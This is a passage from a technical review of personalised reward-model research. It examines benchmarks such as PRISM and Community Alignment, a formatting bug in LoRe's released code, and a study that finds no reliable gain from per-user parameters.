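Zhang and colleagues wanted to check that P-GenRM also works for people with unusual preferences. They converted its written preference analyses into lists of numbers and used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort them into 50 groups called prototypes. They then calculated accuracy within each group and averaged the results with equal weight:

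| Model | Average over PRISM test samples | Average over 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM, 8B | 65.32 | 65.21 |
| SynthesizeMe, 70B | 63.74 | 61.51 |
| Trained shared model, 70B | 63.44 | 60.64 |

P-GenRM was about as accurate in small groups as in large ones, whereas the other two scored over two points lower when small groups counted as much as large ones. This is some evidence that P-GenRM handles rarer preferences better than a shared model does.

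Averaging P-GenRM's accuracy over test pairs or over groups doesn't show how well it does for individuals. Suppose a group contains 90 test pairs from Ana and 10 from Dee, and the model gets 63 of Ana's and 2 of Dee's right. Its accuracy is 70% for Ana and 20% for Dee, so the average over the two people is 45%, but the group's accuracy is 65%. If every group looked like this, the average over pairs and the average over groups would both be 65%, and neither would show the model's low accuracy for people like Dee.

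P-GenRM writes a new analysis for each question, so the groups are not strictly groups of people. The same person can fall into one group when asking for music and another when discussing moral responsibility. Zhang and colleagues show a user whose criteria change in this way.

Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the groups, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The median group had 105 samples, which gives a standard error of about 4.7 points, so chance alone could produce this much variation.

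### New users without their choices

Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new users from a different dataset, LaMP-QA. It contains questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and descriptions of what each person wanted to know. Language models extracted criteria for a good answer from the descriptions, and human annotators checked the criteria. The dataset doesn't record people's choices between answers, so Zhang and colleagues had six language models answer the questions and three models, including two of the six, grade the answers against the criteria. They used the grades to rank the six models in each of three subject areas. P-GenRM, which was trained only on PersonalRewardBench, then scored the same answers using three of each user's earlier interactions.

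They measured how well the rankings matched with Spearman's correlation, which for six items is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Since Σd² is always even, ρ can change only in steps of 2/35, or 0.057. P-GenRM's correlations were 0.543, 0.714 and 0.657, an average of 0.638. The best competitor, a general model with 235 billion parameters, averaged 0.619. The difference is one step in one of the three rankings.

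This is weak evidence about new users for another reason. A reward model could rank the six language models correctly by giving higher scores to answers that are better in general, without predicting what any particular person prefers. Also, no user judged the answers.

### Whose preference a rubric measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from LaMP-QA, but it builds pairs of answers for individual users. It is a different benchmark from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the user's criteria and one that deliberately avoids them. The benchmark always treats the first answer as the correct choice.

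The label shows which of two answers better fits needs that a language model extracted from the user's own description, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can work out what someone asked for. Because the users never saw either answer, the benchmark can't show which one they would have chosen. Someone might prefer an answer that ignores one of their criteria if it is clearer or raises something they hadn't thought of.

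Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct answer 98% to 99% of the time when its prompt included the criteria. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are clear. The labels are much clearer than human choices between AI answers, which people in the study described earlier repeated only 68% of the time. A model that scores well on these pairs may therefore be considerably worse at predicting what people choose.

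Hired annotators rated the answers on a five-point scale to check that the good and bad ones differed only in how well they met the user's needs. The good answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on meeting those needs, and the bad ones about 1.5. But the bad answers also scored lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. Reward models could use this difference even without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time without such information, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between personal criteria and general ideas of a good answer.

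Ma and colleagues also tested whether writing style alone predicts the label. Simple classifiers given only function words such as "the" and "of", or only features such as sentence length, reached 61% to 65% accuracy. The paper concludes that style isn't a reliable shortcut, but these scores are well above 50%, and several of the reward models did no better in one of the three subject areas. If the classifiers judged one answer at a time, they might be more accurate when comparing the two answers in a pair. With normally distributed scores, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% on independent pairs.

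Ma and colleagues trained both the shared and the personalised models on Chatbot Arena choices rather than on the benchmark, so the comparison is fair in that neither kind could adapt to the benchmark's data. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, so the personalised models had no past choices to learn from and relied on a description of the user instead. Adding this description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. According to the implementation notes, even the shared model's "without profile" version received some context about the user, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of knowing about the user.

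In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had three hired annotators compare generic answers with answers adapted to other people. The annotators rated 54.6% of the adapted answers as no better than the generic ones. Language models gave higher ratings, and even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. But the annotators also agreed only modestly with one another, and the researchers conclude that ideally the users themselves should judge.

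### When a model for one user does worse than a shared one

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write up to 30 versions of a text, such as a product review, in a particular user's style, and a reward model pick the best. They scored the chosen version by ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with what the user really wrote. The score is based on each user's own data, but it measures similarity to a past text, which isn't necessarily what the user would prefer to read.

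Zhang and He compared a global reward model, trained on the pooled data of all users, with a separate reward model for each user. The global model had learned from the same people, so adaptation to the dataset can't explain a difference between the two, but it had far more training data than any single user's model. They tested on new texts from the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task, all of whom had been seen in training.

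For product reviews, the separate models picked worse versions than the global model, even though their scores had a slightly higher average correlation with ROUGE (0.43 compared with 0.40). Zhang and He attribute the poor result to the 25% of users for whom the separate model gave nearly the same score to every version, which the global model did for no users. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average correlation already includes those users. Zhang and He approximate the benefit of choosing among versions as proportional to each user's correlation, so the separate models should have done slightly better overall unless they failed mainly where the choice mattered most.

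The result varied by task. For titles of academic papers, the global model did no better than picking at random, and the separate models had a higher average correlation with ROUGE (0.37 versus 0.24).

Zhang and He then changed the separate models to estimate how uncertain each score is and to give less weight in training to examples they can't predict well. The revised models' choices improved steadily on all five tasks as the number of versions to choose from grew, and with 30 versions they closed 51% to 84% of the gap to the best possible choice. The users' histories therefore contained useful personal information that the first separate models had failed to learn.

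## A re-test that separates individual from shared preferences, 2026

If personalisation adds only a point or two, the personal parameters in these reward models may contribute very little. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this with a model whose personal part they could remove after training. On two datasets of real people's choices, they found no reliable benefit from the personal part. They also found a fault in the released code of LoRe, an earlier personalised reward model, that meant a model could identify the preferred answer by its formatting.

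### LoRe and its reported gains

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe each user as a mixture of a few shared tastes. Like MRM, LoRe starts from the numbers that Skywork-Reward computes for a prompt x and an answer y, here a list of 4,096 called e(x, y). It learns K directions in this space, the columns of a matrix V, and each direction gives every answer a score. User u has K weights, w_u, that determine how much each score counts:

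r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, LoRe keeps V fixed and estimates only the weights, so a few of the user's choices might be enough to estimate them.

The table shows accuracy for unseen users, first as the LoRe paper reports it and then as Cai and colleagues found it when they ran LoRe for their own comparison. In both, "shared" means a trained shared model.

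| Dataset | LoRe's paper: shared | LoRe's paper: LoRe | Gain | Cai and colleagues: shared | Cai and colleagues: LoRe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | +10.0 | 64.2 | 63.1 | −1.1 |
| TLDR, 100 pairs per seen user | 60.0 | 66.2 | +6.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 | +0.8 |
| TLDR, 150 pairs per seen user | 64.3 | 66.7 | +2.4 | 68.2 | 68.8 | +0.6 |

On TLDR, the gain shrank mainly because the shared model did much better in the later study, whereas on PRISM, LoRe itself did much worse. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71.0% for both seen and unseen users, although it had fewer than four examples per person on average. Two competing personalised methods were 6 and 12 points less accurate on unseen users than on seen ones.

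Bose and colleagues also report gains on PersonalLLM, of 7.4 points when users differ most and 2.8 when they are most alike. These users are simulated, and each one's preferences are a weighted average of ten reward models' scores, which is the kind of mixture LoRe assumes. The result shows that LoRe works when its assumption is correct, but not that the assumption is correct for real people.

### How formatting gave the answer away

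The fault was in the code that prepared the pairs for the reward model. Suppose that someone asked how to get to the airport and preferred "Take the train." to two other answers. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected answers as a Python list. A template then inserted each into a conversation. Since Python prints a list with its brackets, quotation marks and commas, the reward model received these two texts:

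- Preferred: Take the train.
- Rejected: ['Take the bus.', 'Call a taxi.']

Every rejected text had such marks, and the preferred texts did not. The difference showed up in the 4,096 numbers, so a single direction in V was enough to separate the two kinds of text. The test pairs came from the same code, so the shortcut worked on them too. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. The columns of V had all converged on the direction that detects the formatting, so they did not represent separate tastes that users could weigh differently.

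They then stored both sides as plain text and discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected answer. For those turns, the old code had given the reward model an empty pair of brackets instead. Accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than Skywork-Reward without further training.

The fault doesn't fully explain the published gain. The released code gave 98%, but LoRe's paper reports 71.0%. The formatting was also the same for every user, so a shared model should have learned the shortcut just as easily. Yet the paper's shared model scored only 62.5% over all PRISM users. The paper's experiments may have used a different version of the code or different training settings.

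Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the fault affected the published accuracies. There seems to have been no public reply or correction by early October 2026. The PRISM gain in LoRe's paper is therefore not reliable evidence for personalisation, even though nobody has publicly explained how the fault produced it.

Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second mistake in LoRe's released code. LoRe can pull its directions towards the one that Skywork-Reward uses to compute its scores, but the code took that direction from an internal layer instead of the output layer. Eldagla and colleagues did not re-test LoRe on TLDR, so the rerun by Cai and colleagues is the best available check on LoRe's TLDR results.

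The fault could have spread to papers that reused the code. Cai and colleagues selected PRISM users by much the same rule as the LoRe paper, but none of their models scored unusually high, so their results show no sign of the fault. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also uses LoRe as a baseline and PRISM as a test set, so its data preparation is worth checking.

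### A personal part that can be set to zero

Reward Basis Decomposition, or RBD, uses the same formula as LoRe but splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The part w̄ is shared by all users, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. Setting δ_u to zero for all users leaves a shared reward model. The contribution of the personal parts is the difference in accuracy between the full model and this shared model.

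For example, suppose V gives one score for detail and one for a friendly tone. The shared weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and Dee's personal part is −0.4 and +0.5, so her weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B for detail and 0.8 points lower for friendliness. With the shared weights, A is ahead by 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36. With Dee's weights, it is behind by 0.44. If Dee chose B, the model predicts her choice correctly only when it includes her personal part.

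RBD also allows negative weights, so one user can reward what another dislikes, even with a single direction. LoRe can't do this with K = 1, because everyone's only weight must then be 1. To keep the model from memorising the training pairs, RBD adds a penalty for large rewards:

penalty = λ_pop × ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × average of ‖V δ_u‖² over users

One constant controls the shared part and the other controls the personal part. Eldagla and colleagues chose both using validation data that they kept separate from the test data.

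### Community Alignment

The main test uses the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn, annotators chose the best of four answers. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt.

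The answers in Community Alignment also differ more from one another. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people vary a lot in the values they prefer an answer to express, for example religious or secular ones. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and the models' answers nearly always expressed secular and individualistic values. When they sampled four answers independently from one model, 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. When they asked the model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this second method to create most of the first-turn answers in Community Alignment.

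Eldagla and colleagues kept the English conversations of people with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs each. They set aside 20% of the turns for validation and 20% for testing, so all pairs from one choice were on the same side. Skywork-Reward alone predicted 64.0% of the test pairs. The average accuracies with five or more directions were as follows:

| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs | Compared with Skywork-Reward |
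|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, with corrected code | 99.5 | 61 | −3.2 ± 0.5 |
| RBD | 72.5 | 67 | +3.0 ± 0.4 |

LoRe fitted the training pairs almost perfectly but predicted new pairs less accurately than Skywork-Reward, the model it started from. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LoRe, because it ran without the pull towards Skywork-Reward's own direction, while RBD had carefully tuned penalties. Eldagla and colleagues say that running without the pull favours LoRe most, but a strong pull should have raised LoRe's accuracy, since Skywork-Reward scored higher.

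More importantly, when Eldagla and colleagues set every personal part of RBD to zero, accuracy changed by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, or about six of roughly 9,000 test pairs. All of RBD's three-point gain therefore came from the shared part.

They checked two other explanations. The penalty might have kept the personal parts too small to matter, but their contribution stayed within the noise for all nine values of λ_δ, including zero. The users might also have had too few pairs, but neither the 141 users with at least 200 pairs nor the 37 with at least 250 showed a gain.

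### New users

For the few-shot test, Eldagla and colleagues trained RBD on 140 users and then fitted only δ_u for each of the other 60. The table shows accuracy on the new users' remaining pairs, averaged over three runs:

| Pairs from each new user | Skywork-Reward | Shared part only | With personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
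| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Adapting to the person never helped. The 1.24-point loss with five pairs is within the variation between runs, so it isn't clear that adaptation did harm. Five pairs are also very little information, because one choice among four answers gives up to three pairs, so all five may come from only two choices.

The shared part, by contrast, was 2.9 points better than Skywork-Reward on people it had not been fitted to. In another test, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users in half and fitted a model to each half. The shared direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's test pairs, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction. The shared direction evidently applies across this group of people.

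The gain from a shared direction doesn't apply to every dataset. A direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below Skywork-Reward's 63.6% on the same pairs. The gain is therefore what the previous section called adaptation to the dataset.

Some of it could also come from overlapping prompts. The split keeps each user's turn together, but Eldagla and colleagues don't mention keeping all users' choices on the same prompt together. If they didn't, the training data could have included other people's choices on the test prompts. That would help the shared part, but it can't explain why the personal part added nothing.

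### A missing comparison

Eldagla and colleagues remove the personal parts only after training. They don't report the same model trained with δ_u fixed at zero from the start, which would be the usual shared baseline. The closest substitute is a logistic regression on the pooled training pairs. In one division of the data, it scored 64.9% on Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for RBD's shared part. (The 70.5% is from a separate fit and is higher than the average of 67% in the main experiment, a difference the paper doesn't explain.)

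Both models are a single direction in the same space, so the 5.6-point gap must come from how they were trained. RBD's penalties may have been better tuned, or its personal parameters may absorb individual quirks during training and leave a cleaner shared direction. In the second case, the personal parameters would improve the shared model even though they are useless after training. Training RBD without them, with equally careful tuning, would show which explanation is right.

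### PRISM and three controls

On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 users and 15,754 test pairs, with a median of 15 pairs per user. Skywork-Reward scored 59.0%, and RBD's shared part scored 63.3%. These figures are close to those of Cai and colleagues.

Eldagla and colleagues tested for individual preferences by scoring each user's test pairs with a direction fitted to that user and then with one fitted to another user chosen at random. If people's tastes differ and the model has learned them, the swap should lower accuracy. The difference in accuracy was approximately zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

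A method that can't detect individual preferences would give the same result, so RBD was also tested on 60 simulated users with known preferences. Each user likes some of ten properties of an answer, such as a particular style, and dislikes others. All 60 judged answers from the same pool of 1,200. If each had judged only answers written for them, a single shared direction could have learned to recognise those answers. For 37% of the pairs, at least two users had opposite preferences. On new prompts, a shared direction predicted 52.2% of choices and a user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Using another user's direction instead lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points in this run and by an average of 40 over four runs.

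These simulated choices are much easier to predict than those of real people, who are much less consistent. Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs on which a simulated user was nearly indifferent, and the remaining choices follow a fixed rule exactly. Even so, RBD matched only about half of the users to their own direction rather than another user's.

The third control plants an artificial preference in the PRISM data. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, removed any existing preference along it and then shifted the numbers for each pair. For half of the users, the preferred answer now lay further along the direction, and for the other half it lay further in the opposite direction. These are the results for a random direction:

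| Size of the planted shift | RBD | One direction for everyone | User's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 53.2 | 89.8 |

The size is relative to the median length of the real differences between answers. RBD clearly recovered the planted preference from about 15 pairs per user and did equally well when the direction stood for confidence or fluency.

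But even the smaller shift is very large. If the real differences pointed equally in all directions, their typical size along any one direction would be 1/√4096, or 1/64, of their length. A shift of 0.5 is 32 times that. In practice, some directions matter much more than others, but the planted preference is still probably far stronger than most real ones. Accuracy hardly changed when the shift became eight times larger, so 0.5 was already enough for RBD to do about as well as it could. Testing shifts of 0.02 or 0.1 would have shown how weak a preference the method can find.

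The planted preference is also simple, since users differ along a single direction. RBD can learn this direction from everyone's choices together and then only has to work out which side each person is on. If real tastes differ in a dozen ways, RBD would have to learn much more about each person from 15 pairs.

### What the null result rules out

Fifteen training pairs per person can be enough to learn a simple preference. Suppose half of all users tend to prefer detailed answers, half tend to prefer brief ones, and each person follows this tendency in 60% of choices. A shared model would be right half the time. A model that compares answers by detail and follows the majority of each person's 15 training pairs would identify the tendency correctly for 79% of people and predict 55.7% of their test choices. With 150 pairs, it would predict nearly 60%. The 5.7-point gain over the shared model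 would be easy to detect in 15,754 test pairs. This calculation assumes independent pairs, which pairs from the same PRISM conversation are not, but the data should still reveal a strong and simple division between users.

The result is weaker evidence against subtler preferences. All the tests use one frozen reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer. Its numbers may leave out details that matter only to some users, and reweighting the numbers can't restore them. RBD's rewards are also linear, so it can't easily represent someone who likes jokes in casual conversations but not in medical advice. The Community Alignment test covers only 200 users and excludes the 66% of the dataset's comparisons that aren't in English, so it may miss differences between cultures. The paper is also a preprint, and other researchers haven't yet replicated its results.

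Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They conclude only that RBD couldn't recover useful individual preferences from these representations and data, and they don't claim that people have none.

Part of the problem with PRISM may be that its answers are too similar. Someone who wants a religious answer can't show it by choosing between two secular ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between PRISM answers according to a fixed value, such as tradition, and then trained other models on its choices. The training hardly moved the models towards the value. When the researchers repeated this with answers written to be diverse, the trained models expressed the value better than the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

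The planted preference avoids this obstacle because the shift makes every pair of answers differ along the chosen direction. The control shows that RBD can learn a strong preference when the answers differ in the relevant way, but not that PRISM's answers do. The lack of a gain on Community Alignment is harder to explain by a lack of relevant differences, since many of its answers were written to express different values.

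The prompts that at least ten people judged could help settle the matter. They show how often people given the same answers choose differently, and therefore the most a personalised model could gain.

### Shuffled users in recommender systems

A study of video recommendation gives a reason to be careful with swapping. Recommender systems often combine information such as a video's images, sound and text, and some learn separate weights for each user. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six of these weighting methods on the same base system. They compared each method with a single set of weights for all users, and with a version of itself that gave each user the weights of an equally active user.

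The shared weights raised accuracy by 1.9, 3.6 and 3.5 points on three video datasets, compared with ignoring the content of the videos. None of the six versions of personal weights beat the shared weights on all datasets and measures, and the few gains were below one point.

The two comparisons sometimes disagreed sharply. On a dataset of 27,285 users, one version lost 4.64 points when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the users, which looks like strong evidence of personalisation. Yet with the correct weights it was 0.69 points worse than the shared weights:

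| Version | Correct minus shuffled weights | Correct minus shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +4.64 | −0.69 |
| With a separate input for the weights | +0.02 | −0.50 |

The original version calculated a user's weights from the same learned vector as the rest of the prediction. The two parts had adapted to each other during training, so using another user's weights made the predictions worse even though the weights contained no useful information about taste. When Zheng and colleagues calculated the weights from a separate input, shuffling them between users barely worsened the predictions.

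A drop in performance after swapping users therefore shows only that the model depends on having the right person's parameters. To show that personalisation is useful, the model must also beat a good shared model. In the RBD study, neither swapping users nor removing the personal part made a difference, so the two tests agree.

Zheng and colleagues shuffle the annotators' identities only after training, because a false identity that stays the same in training and testing works as well as a real one.

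They also planted preferences of four different strengths, and their measures of individual differences rose steadily with strength. At the weakest level, the learned weights identified a user's planted preference only slightly better than chance on one dataset, with an ROC AUC of 0.57, so they could have missed very weak preferences. The study is also only indirectly relevant to reward models. Its shared-weight system still learns which videos each user likes, and only the weights for images, sound and text are the same for everyone.

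### Studies that report a gain

Researchers disagree about whether personalised reward models beat shared ones. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing LoRe among the studies that report a gain, and 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which shared models often did as well or better.

Many of the reported gains were measured on constructed users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses PersonalLLM and two datasets in which preferences are constructed from different qualities of an answer. Like the simulated users in the RBD study, such data can show that a method finds individual differences when they exist.

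Kang's mathematical analysis suggests why real users may be harder to predict than simulated ones. He studies reward models of the same general form as LoRe and RBD, in a system that keeps learning from its users' choices. He assumes, among other things, that each user has a clear favourite among the possible answers. Under these assumptions, the system's total loss from poor recommendations stays limited if users are diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in the reward space that could change which answer is best. Otherwise, the loss grows at least logarithmically. Researchers can build this diversity into simulated users, but a real dataset may lack it.

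The best evidence for a gain with real people is that MRM and P-GenRM (Zhang and colleagues) slightly outperformed trained shared models, as described in the previous section.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the RBD study. Cai and colleagues used 20 runs, so they could detect a smaller effect than the few-shot test could with three. P-GenRM uses the text of a person's earlier choices rather than fixed numbers, and its test cases were selected to favour personalisation.

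But both models differ from their shared baselines in more than the personal part, so some of their gains may not come from modeling individual users. The RBD study avoids this by comparing a model with itself. The same test would be easy to run on MRM by giving every unseen user the starting weights and changing nothing else.
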